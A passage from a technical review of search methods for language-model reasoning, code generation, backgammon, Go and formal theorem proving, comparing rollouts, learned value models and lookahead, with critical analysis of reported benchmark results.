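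The first signal is the change in confidence, which compares the average log probability of the words in the new future with that of the future simulated one step earlier. The second is agreement, which the search measures by grouping futures with similar wording. A step scores higher if its future falls in a large group. A softmax with temperature 0.6 turns each signal into weights that add up to 1, and a step's score is the sum of its two weights.

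In an example with four candidate steps, the first raises the policy's confidence by 0.3, but its future is unlike the others, so its group contains a quarter of the futures. The other three leave confidence unchanged, and their futures form one group. The first step gets 0.35 for confidence and 0.13 for agreement, a total of 0.48. Each of the others gets 0.22 and 0.29, a total of 0.51. Agreement narrowly outweighs confidence here, but the search picks steps at random, favoring high scores, so the first step still has a good chance of being chosen. When at least 70% of the futures fall in one group, the search stops simulating and the policy finishes normally.

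Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Martingale Foresight Sampling*, replaced the two signals with one, the expected rise in the policy's confidence in its own future, averaged over several rollouts. They also drop solutions that fall far behind the best one, and take a majority vote among those that survive. The averages below cover six benchmarks of mathematics, science, logic and reading comprehension, and costs are relative to writing one solution:

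| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Cost | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 44.9% | 1 | 40.7% | 1 |
| MCTS, policy scores its own steps | 53.8% | 134 | 44.3% | 115 |
| φ-Decoding without futures | 56.6% | 9 | 41.5% | 15 |
| φ-Decoding | 59.5% | 48 | 47.6% | 44 |
| Martingale Foresight Sampling | 60.2% | 33 | 48.6% | 35 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of looking ahead. Simulating futures added 3.0 points for Llama, with five times the computation, and 6.1 points for Mistral, with three times. Over 40% of Mistral's gain came from one benchmark, the reading-comprehension test ReClor. On that test, the version without simulated futures scored 42.4%, well below the 52.2% of a single ordinary solution, so part of the gain only made up for accuracy lost to the rest of the method.

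These results seem more favorable to lookahead than those of Snell and colleagues, but the alternatives to it are weaker here. Without lookahead, φ-Decoding can score a step only by the policy's confidence in it, which is a much poorer guide than a PRM trained on rollouts. Xu and colleagues' result suggests that some lookahead is better than none when there is no PRM, but it doesn't show that lookahead would improve a PRM's scores.

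The table also omits the most obvious baseline, a majority vote. The compute φ-Decoding uses on Llama would be enough to sample 48 independent solutions from the policy and take the most common answer. The MCTS row follows a 2023 design in which the policy evaluates its own steps, so it represents other searches poorly and is little evidence of how MCTS would perform with a trained scorer.

Differences in set-up between studies can affect accuracy more than these methods do. Xu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own solves 31.0% of the MATH-500 problems, and that φ-Decoding raises this to 38.2%. Jiang and colleagues report 48.2% for the same model, before any further training, on what appears to be the same set of 500 problems. Differences in prompts, sampling settings and answer checking probably explain the gap between the two baselines. Gains within one study are still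 meaningful, but accuracy figures from different studies can't be ranked.

The newer method's lead of 0.7 points on Llama is also hard to interpret. The figures Li and colleagues report for all the other methods are identical to those in φ-Decoding, which suggests that they copied the results instead of rerunning the tests. Their own method ran at a slightly higher sampling temperature, with eight partial solutions, eight candidates for each, and a final vote that φ-Decoding lacks. The vote alone might account for the 0.7 points.

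Li and colleagues base their theory on the favourable game from probability, a quantity that rises on average from step to step, and look for reasoning whose confidence score behaves this way. On ReClor, the average change was −0.46 for correct solutions and −1.03 for incorrect ones. The score separates the two groups, but it fell on average in both, so correct reasoning didn't behave as the theory requires. The score is also a different kind of quantity from the value of a partial solution, which neither rises nor falls on average while the policy writes freely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a policy whose confidence is well calibrated. A policy that is confident about a common mistake will give high scores to continuations containing it, and more rollouts won't correct this.

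### One more step, then a learned value

A search can also combine a very short rollout with a value model trained for the policy in use. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) did this for programming in *ReST-RL*. They ran MCTS on training problems, rewarded each finished program with the share of tests it passed, and trained a value model on the averages the search collected. On new problems, the value model replaces the tests. The search adds one line of code to a partial program and scores the result with the value model, which also chooses among the finished programs.

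They state that, under certain assumptions, this one-step rollout has the right average and no more variance than a full rollout. The reason is that the variance of a full rollout has two parts. Write *R* for the final reward and $S_1$ for the partial solution after one more step:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}(V(S_1) \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid S_1)\right]$$

A rollout's score varies because of luck in the next step and luck in everything after it. An exact value model removes the second source of variance, because it returns the average over all later continuations. For step A in the example, a full rollout checked against the answer has a variance of 0.2475. The next step contributes 0.1225, since it leads to either a 0.80 or a 0.10 chance of a correct answer, and the later steps contribute 0.125. Replacing those later steps with an exact value cuts the typical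 error from 0.50 to 0.35.

A real value model replaces the luck it removes with its own error, so the advantage depends on what that error is like. If the error averages zero and is unrelated to the next step, the one-step rollout from A is at least as precise as a full one as long as the model's typical error is below 0.35. This condition is easy to meet in the middle of a solution but harder to meet near the end or on very hard problems. If every next step has a 99% chance of leading to success, the remaining luck has a typical size of only 0.10, and a model with a typical error of 0.20 makes the score worse.

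The assumption of zero average error matters more. If the model gives A2 a score of 0.70 instead of 0.10, one-step rollouts from A average 0.75 instead of 0.45, no matter how many the search runs. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, since the model will often make similar errors on similar lines of code. The proof therefore covers random errors that average out, but not systematic overrating.

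Each method in the next table examined 100 candidate programs per problem, and the scores are averages over six coding benchmarks. The outcome model scores only complete programs.

| Policy | One program | Best-of-100, outcome model | MCTS, outcome model | MCTS, value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 53.1% | 53.8% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.3% | 59.2% | 58.8% | 65.2% |
| DS-Coder-6.7B | 49.3% | 54.2% | 54.7% | 57.6% |
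| OpenCI-DS-6.7B | 48.6% | 53.7% | 53.5% | 56.9% |

Zhoubian and colleagues report leads of 11.2%, 8.9%, 8.3% and 8.3% over the strongest alternative, but those figures match the gains over a single program. The leads over the best alternative in each row are smaller but still sizeable, at 7.7, 6.0, 2.9 and 3.2 points. MCTS with the outcome model was hardly better than best-of-100 with the same model, so tree search alone added little, and the gain came with the new scorer. The last two columns differ both in what the scorer learned from and in when the search applies it, so they can't show how much early scoring contributed.

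Zhoubian and colleagues compared best-of-N with MCTS on 500 problems from the APPS benchmark, using the same policy and value model for both and giving each about 41.5 seconds per problem. Best-of-N, which could write and score 260 programs in that time, reached 61.9%, and MCTS reached 64.2%. Using the scores during the search rather than only at the end therefore added 2.3 points. With 500 problems, that difference is only about one standard error of either score, but matching the running time makes this one of the fairer comparisons of search with best-of-N. The test doesn't include a search with full rollouts.

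Zhoubian and colleagues also tested a value model with a policy it wasn't built for, using a version of Qwen3-8B that had improved through further training. On APPS, the new version scored 56.5% alone, 63.0% with a value model built for the original version, and 64.2% with one built for the new version. On BigCodeBench, the figures were 47.6%, 49.6% and 50.6%. The moderate mismatch lowered scores by about one point, so the older value model still provided most of the benefit.

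The value model, trained only on code, also helped outside programming. With the original policy, it raised accuracy on MATH from 78.0% to 82.8%, but the gains on Omni-MATH and on the science questions of GPQA were about one point or less. These gains are relative to a single solution, and a majority vote among many solutions often brings a gain of this size without any scorer.

### Long reasoning traces

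Reasoning models write thousands of tokens in which they try ideas, abandon them and correct themselves. It is unclear what counts as a step in such text, and Wang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's R1 report, which found it "challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning". Labelling every step in text this long would also take a lot of resources. Wang and colleagues cite the R1 report again when they say that attempts to extend PRMs to such models have had limited success.

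Their value model avoids the problem by scoring blocks of 4,096 tokens, whatever these contain. To test it, they used problems from four competitions, the AIME and HMMT contests of 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Every method had a budget of 256 solutions per problem, according to the table of results, though the abstract gives 64. A plain majority vote reached 39.7%. The other methods all ended with a vote in which each solution counts in proportion to its score:

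| Scorer | Weighted vote among independent solutions | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model of Wang and colleagues, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Preference-trained model on the same data, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The value model improved on the plain vote by 6.0 points, of which 3.5 came from weighting finished solutions and 2.5 from guiding the search. The two older PRMs are nearly five times as large, but search with them added only 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that long traces are too unlike the short solutions these PRMs were trained on. Cinquin and colleagues also found one of these PRMs too weak to improve on best-of-8.

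Wang and colleagues also replaced the guided choice of blocks with a random one and kept everything else the same, including the branching and the final weighted vote. Accuracy fell at every budget. A search that guided half of its branches and chose randomly in the other half had accuracy roughly in between. These results are good evidence that the block scores contain useful information about unfinished solutions. However, when the search returned the single highest-scoring solution instead of taking a weighted vote, it no longer had a clear advantage over independent sampling.

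Some of the gain may come from more solutions finishing within the length limit. The value model learned to treat solutions that hit the limit as failures, and this policy often hits it. Guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 without guidance. A search that selects traces likely to finish will answer more questions under a fixed limit, even if its reasoning is no better. This is useful in practice, but the benefit would shrink with a higher limit.

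The advantage was also smaller for the largest policy. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a budget of 128 solutions, guided search reached 56.4%, compared with 50.5% for a plain vote. With 14 billion parameters and a budget of 64, it reached 61.0%, compared with 59.6%. On AIME 2025, the larger model did worse with guided search (59.6%) than with a plain vote (67.0%). The advantage probably shrank because the value model was trained on rollouts from the smallest policy. If weighting the vote accounts for the same share of the gain at 14 billion parameters as it did at 1.5 billion, guiding the search added less than one percentage point for the 14-billion-parameter model.

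Simulated futures have had mixed results on reasoning models. Xu and colleagues tested two methods on AIME 2024 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, which solved 37.8% of the problems on its own. φ-Decoding raised this to 46.7%, while Predictive-Decoding, which selects continuations by their probability under the policy, lowered it to 20.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is fewer than three problems and well within chance. The drop is about five problems and harder to attribute to chance. On the same test, Predictive-Decoding improved the ordinary Llama model from 9.2% to 13.3%. One possible reason for the difference is that a reasoning model often needs to break off to raise a doubt or try a new approach, and a search for probable text would tend to skip those turns. Newer work by Li and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because its tests use ordinary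 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

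## What changes when the final answer can be checked?

In some tasks, a program can check the end of a rollout during the search, so no vote or learned model is needed to score it. The rules of a game determine who won, tests show whether code gives the right output, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof. Even so, rollouts are much more useful in some of these tasks than in others. They made weak backgammon programs strong, but the best Go programs eventually stopped using them, and they are of little use for finding proofs.

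### Backgammon: tens of thousands of rollouts for one move

*Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994) presented rollouts as a way to improve a backgammon program's moves during play. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) then tested them with base policies of very different strength. For each legal move, the program plays the game to the end many times with random dice, using the same base policy for both sides. It averages the points won or lost and makes the move with the best average.

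A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, and good ones often differ by only 0.01 points. A game is worth 1, 2 or 3 points, so the standard error in an even position is still at least 0.01 after 10,000 rollouts. Dropping moves that were clearly worse than the best, or practically equal to it, reduced the total from hundreds of thousands of rollouts to tens of thousands. Choosing one move still took about a million decisions by the base policy. This was feasible because the simplest policies needed about 0.2 milliseconds per decision and the work was split across 32 processors.

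The table gives the average points per game against TD-Gammon, a strong neural network program that played here without looking ahead:

| Base policy | Alone | With full rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| Same network with added noise | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| Simple network with extra features | −0.32 | +0.04 |

Rollouts brought all three policies from beginner or intermediate level to about TD-Gammon's level. They even helped a policy that moved at random, reducing its average loss per move, compared with the best move, from 0.330 to 0.131 points on 800 test positions. Rollouts helped because a better position wins more often even when the moves are random. But 0.131 was still more than three times the simple network's loss of 0.040 without rollouts. More rollouts would measure the results of random play more exactly, but those results are a poor guide to good moves.

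Stronger networks were at least 100 times slower, so they couldn't play thousands of games to the end. Tesauro and Galperin stopped these rollouts after 7 or 11 steps and used the network to score the final position. A small network's loss fell from 0.0152 to 0.0032, well below the 0.0075 of the best player with full rollouts. The loss of TD-Gammon's network fell from 0.0120 to 0.0018, but the test was graded using rollouts by that same network, which may have made its loss look smaller. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006.

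These shortened rollouts are a form of lookahead, which did worse than beam search in the 2024 test by Snell and colleagues. One important difference is that Snell and colleagues scored each candidate by a single greedy continuation, whereas the backgammon program averaged many random ones. In the earlier calculation, the randomness of the path added a variance of 0.03 over three steps of lookahead. Averaging 100 independent paths would reduce this to 0.0003. It would also cancel the part of the network's error that varies between endpoints, but not an error common to all of them. Snell and colleagues also compared methods at equal computing budgets, whereas the backgammon network took far less computing time without rollouts than with them.

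### Go: from rollouts to a mixture to a network alone

Before 2016, the strongest Go programs used MCTS with full rollouts and played at a strong amateur level. AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, scored each new position *s* in two ways and combined the results:

$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s) + \lambda z$$

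Here *v* is the score from a value network, *z* is the result of one rollout to the end of the game, and λ was 0.5.

AlphaGo's rollouts used a simple policy that chose a move in 2 microseconds and predicted 24% of expert moves. Its policy network predicted about 56% but took 3 milliseconds per move, so rollouts with it would have taken 1,500 times as long. The value network let the search benefit indirectly from this stronger play, because it had learned to predict the winners of games that an improved version of the policy network played against itself.

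AlphaGo's value network was trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game. An earlier version trained on every position from a set of human games, and it memorised the results. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new games. Value models for reasoning may also memorise outcomes if they train on every step of a solution, because many nearly identical texts then share one outcome.

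A single score from the value network predicted the winner better than the average of 100 fast rollouts. It came close to the accuracy of rollouts with the stronger policy, using 15,000 times less computation. When Silver and colleagues tested complete programs, however, the comparison was less clear. The table shows their Elo ratings, on a scale where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games:

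| Position score | Search with policy network | Search without policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts and value network | 2890 | 2077 |
| Rollouts only | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |

With the policy network choosing which moves to explore, rollouts alone rated 239 points higher than the value network alone. In direct games, rollouts won 61%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 69%, so their lead was probably smaller than the ratings suggest. Without the policy network, the value network rated higher than rollouts. When both programs used the policy network, the rollouts-only program gave it all eight GPUs, while the value-only program gave it two and used the other six for the value network, so these results don't isolate the quality of the two scores.

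The case for combining them is much stronger. The mixture won 95% of its games against rollouts alone and 99% against the value network alone. Silver and colleagues explain that the network approximates the results of strong play, whereas rollouts give exact results for weaker play. The two scores therefore tend to have different errors. If both have a typical error of 0.20 and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.14. The search also averages rollouts from many positions below each move, which removes much of their random error, but averaging does not remove the network's consistent mistakes. This may explain why rollouts did so well in play even though the network judged individual positions better.

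AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped rollouts. A single network suggests moves and scores unfinished positions, while the search scores finished games by the rules of Go. The network starts from random weights and trains on games that the search plays against itself, so its scores predict the results of play with search, which is much stronger than play by the network alone. Better scores make the search stronger, which in turn produces better training games.

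AlphaGo Zero, which used no rollouts, beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. But its network design had also changed, and two of those changes each added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design and training algorithm but kept rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. This result shows that a program can play at the highest level without rollouts, but not whether rollouts helped or hurt, because Master also used handcrafted features and began its training on human games.

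The balance shifted because the network improved while the fast rollout policy remained weak. If the errors of the two scores are independent and average zero, the best weight for the rollout score is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_r^2}$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_r$ are the typical errors of the network and the rollouts. With errors of 0.20 each, the best weight is 0.5. If the network's error falls to 0.05, the best weight falls to about 0.06, and adding rollouts reduces the error by only 3%. At that point the computing time is better spent on exploring more positions.

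Go suits learned values especially well because self-play supplies as many new, correctly scored games as the developer has the compute to play. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run used 29 million games. Someone training a value model for mathematics can sample more solutions, but needs problems with known answers to label them.

### Code: rollouts that run the program

An unfinished program usually can't run, so the planning-guided decoding method of Zhang and colleagues completes each partial program and scores it by the share of public tests the completed version passes. The search works token by token, considering the three most probable next tokens at each point and exploring more probable tokens more often. It completes each partial program greedily, so one rollout per partial program is enough.

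Greedy rollouts can mislead a search that later finishes its solution by sampling. This method avoids the problem by keeping every completed program and returning the one with the best test result, so each rollout both scores a partial program and provides a possible final answer. The search also reuses an earlier greedy completion when it reaches a partial program that matches the completion's opening. Reusing completions and saved token predictions cut the running time on 100 problems from 2,206 to 1,312 seconds.

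Zhang and colleagues compared the method with three others on programming problems, allowing each up to 256 generations. Beam search here ranks programs by their probability under the policy, without using the tests. Sampling with a filter generates complete programs independently and returns the one that passes the most public tests. The population search repeatedly resamples a set of partial programs, favouring those whose completions pass more tests. The results below are for a GPT-2 policy. "Tests" is the average share of hidden tests passed, and "solved" is the share of problems on which the program passes every hidden test.

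| Method | APPS introductory: tests | Solved | APPS competition: tests | Solved | CodeContests: tests | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 12.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Sampling with a filter | 25.2% | 13.8% | 11.9% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| Population search | 24.1% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Planning-guided decoding | 26.7% | 13.1% | 12.9% | 3.1% | 24.1% | 4.8% |

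Sampling programs and filtering them with the tests gets most of the improvement over beam search without scoring any partial programs. Planning-guided decoding adds between 1 and 4 percentage points to the share of tests passed, but its effect on the number of problems solved is less certain. It solved slightly fewer introductory problems than sampling did, and it solved eight of 165 CodeContests problems instead of six. The population search also used completions to score partial programs, but it usually did worse than independent sampling, so even when the final answer can be checked, rollouts help only if the search uses their scores well.

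The introductory results also show a weakness of partial credit. The search passed more hidden tests on average but solved fewer problems. A program that handles only the easy cases can score well, and the search may keep refining it instead of trying a different approach that would handle every case.

Passing every public test doesn't prove that a program is correct either. One of the problems is to write a program that replaces every letter of a word with an x. The sample input is "sardine", and the expected output is seven x's. A program that always prints seven x's passes this test but fails on any word of a different length. Real failures are usually less obvious. A program may mishandle an empty list or the largest allowed number, and the search can't distinguish it from a correct program if no public test covers that case.

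For the APPS problems, Zhang and colleagues made half of each problem's tests public, which is more than a programmer often has. They found that even a small number of tests helped. When a problem has no tests, a language model can write them. In their trial, planning-guided decoding with model-written tests still solved more problems than beam search. But if the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may misread the problem and write a wrong program and a test that accepts it.

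*PaT* (2026), short for planning after trial, starts with a direct attempt at the whole program. Its planner can then split the task into smaller specifications, and the final program combines a new main function with helper functions that have passed their own checks. This allows parts of the program to be checked before the whole is finished. A rollout for a helper function is also shorter and more likely to succeed than one for the full program.

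Zhang and colleagues suggested that a learned value function could one day predict how many tests a partial program would pass. Zhoubian and colleagues later trained such a model on the test results of completed programs. Searching with it raised Qwen3-8B's score on 500 APPS problems from 11.8% to 41.5%. The search helped less as the policy improved. With a matching value model, it raised the score from 40.3% to 53.8% for a policy trained with standard reinforcement learning, and by just under eight points for the best policy, which was trained with the group's own method. Neither group compared a learned value with public tests inside the same search, so it isn't clear which would guide a search better when both are available.

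### Formal proofs: an exact check that rollouts rarely reach

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a user proves a theorem by applying tactics, commands that replace a goal with simpler subgoals. For example, a user can prove that *n* ≤ *m* implies *n + k* ≤ *m + k* by starting with the induction tactic, which creates one subgoal for *k* = 0 and another for the step from *k* to *k* + 1. The proof is complete when no subgoals remain. The checker then confirms the proof, even if an unreliable method found it.

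Rollouts in theorem proving can be checked exactly, but they almost never reach a finished proof. Suppose a theorem needs ten tactics and the policy writes a suitable one 30% of the time at each step. A completion succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about once in 170,000 attempts, so eight rollouts from almost any partial proof would all score 0. If each suitable tactic could be identified as soon as the policy wrote it, the search would need to try only about 33 tactics in total. Good scores for intermediate goals can therefore greatly reduce the search needed to find a proof.

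*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) gives three reasons why proof search is harder than search in games. First, the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so there is no fixed list of legal moves. Second, a proof needs *all* the subgoals that a tactic creates, whereas a game program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies. Third, a bad tactic often produces a subgoal that can't be proved, while a weak move in Go needn't lose the game. The checker may still accept such a tactic, because it only confirms that proving the subgoals would prove the original goal.

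Their search uses a learned critic instead of rollouts. The critic estimates the chance that the search will prove a goal, which can be high even when a single completion by the policy would almost certainly fail. A goal's value is exactly 1 once the search has proved it, and 0 if the checker has rejected every tactic the policy tried or those tactics led only to other failed goals. A value of 1 is always correct, but a provable goal can get a 0 if the policy never proposed the right tactic.

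The value of a tactic is the product of the values of its subgoals:

$$v(g) = \prod_{c} v(c)$$

If one tactic creates two subgoals with values of 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.40, so a tactic with a single subgoal at 0.6 scores higher. If the search then proves the first of the two subgoals, the product rises to 0.50. Multiplication makes sense here, unlike for PRMs with rollout labels, because the subgoals are separate tasks that must all succeed. However, it assumes that the subgoals succeed independently, and it compounds errors. If the critic overrates each of four subgoals by 10%, the product is 46% too high.

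With a model trained on human proofs, this search proved 65.4% of held-out theorems in the Metamath system, compared with 56.5% for the previous best method. It proved 82.6% after the model had also trained on its own attempts at these test theorems, without access to their human proofs. Both results measure complete systems, so they don't show how much the critic contributed.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that also combines learning with a formal checker. Like AlphaGo Zero, it guides its search with a learned value rather than random completions. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score that Nature Asia (2025) describes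 as equivalent to a silver medal. This is strong evidence for the combined approach, but it doesn't show how much any one component contributed.

A wrong value does less damage in formal proofs than in ordinary mathematical reasoning. When a PRM overrates a step such as A2 in the earlier example, the search may return a wrong sum. A critic that overrates an unprovable goal makes the search waste time and may make it run out of budget, but can't make it return a false proof. A proof system can therefore use a flawed learned value quite safely, as long as it still finds the proofs it needs.

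### The conditions that favour rollouts

Rollouts work best with a reliable check, a success rate well above zero, short continuations, and a policy close to the one that will finish the solution. The first three conditions affect one another. Let *p* be the true success rate of a partial solution. For the typical error of a rollout score to be half of *p*, the search needs

$$K = \frac{4(1-p)}{p}$$

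rollouts. The table shows what this means for a solution with 200 or 10,000 tokens left to write. The last column assumes that the check accepts every correct ending and one in 50 wrong ones.

| True success rate | Rollouts needed | Tokens, 200 left | Tokens, 10,000 left | Accepted endings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 800 | 40,000 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 36 | 7,200 | 360,000 | 15% |
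| 0.01 | 396 | 79,200 | 4.0 million | 66% |

A check that errs once in 50 times is good enough for an easy problem, but if the policy solves a problem less than once in 50 attempts, most of the endings the check accepts are wrong. Harder problems therefore need more thorough tests. Formal proof checkers don't accept wrong proofs, but policies find correct proofs so rarely that rollouts are still uninformative.

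Rollouts take less compute and become more precise towards the end of a solution, where the value networks of Kazemnejad and colleagues were least accurate. A search could therefore use a learned model for early steps and rollouts for late ones, provided it can check the final answers.

The last condition is that the rollout and the actual solution are completed in the same way. In planning-guided decoding, the rollout can become the final program, so there is no mismatch. In Go, there was a mismatch because the fast rollout policy played far worse than the search that used it. The same problem can arise when a single language model writes everything, if the search continues to choose among its steps. In the earlier example, rollouts underrate A for any search that can distinguish A1 from A2.
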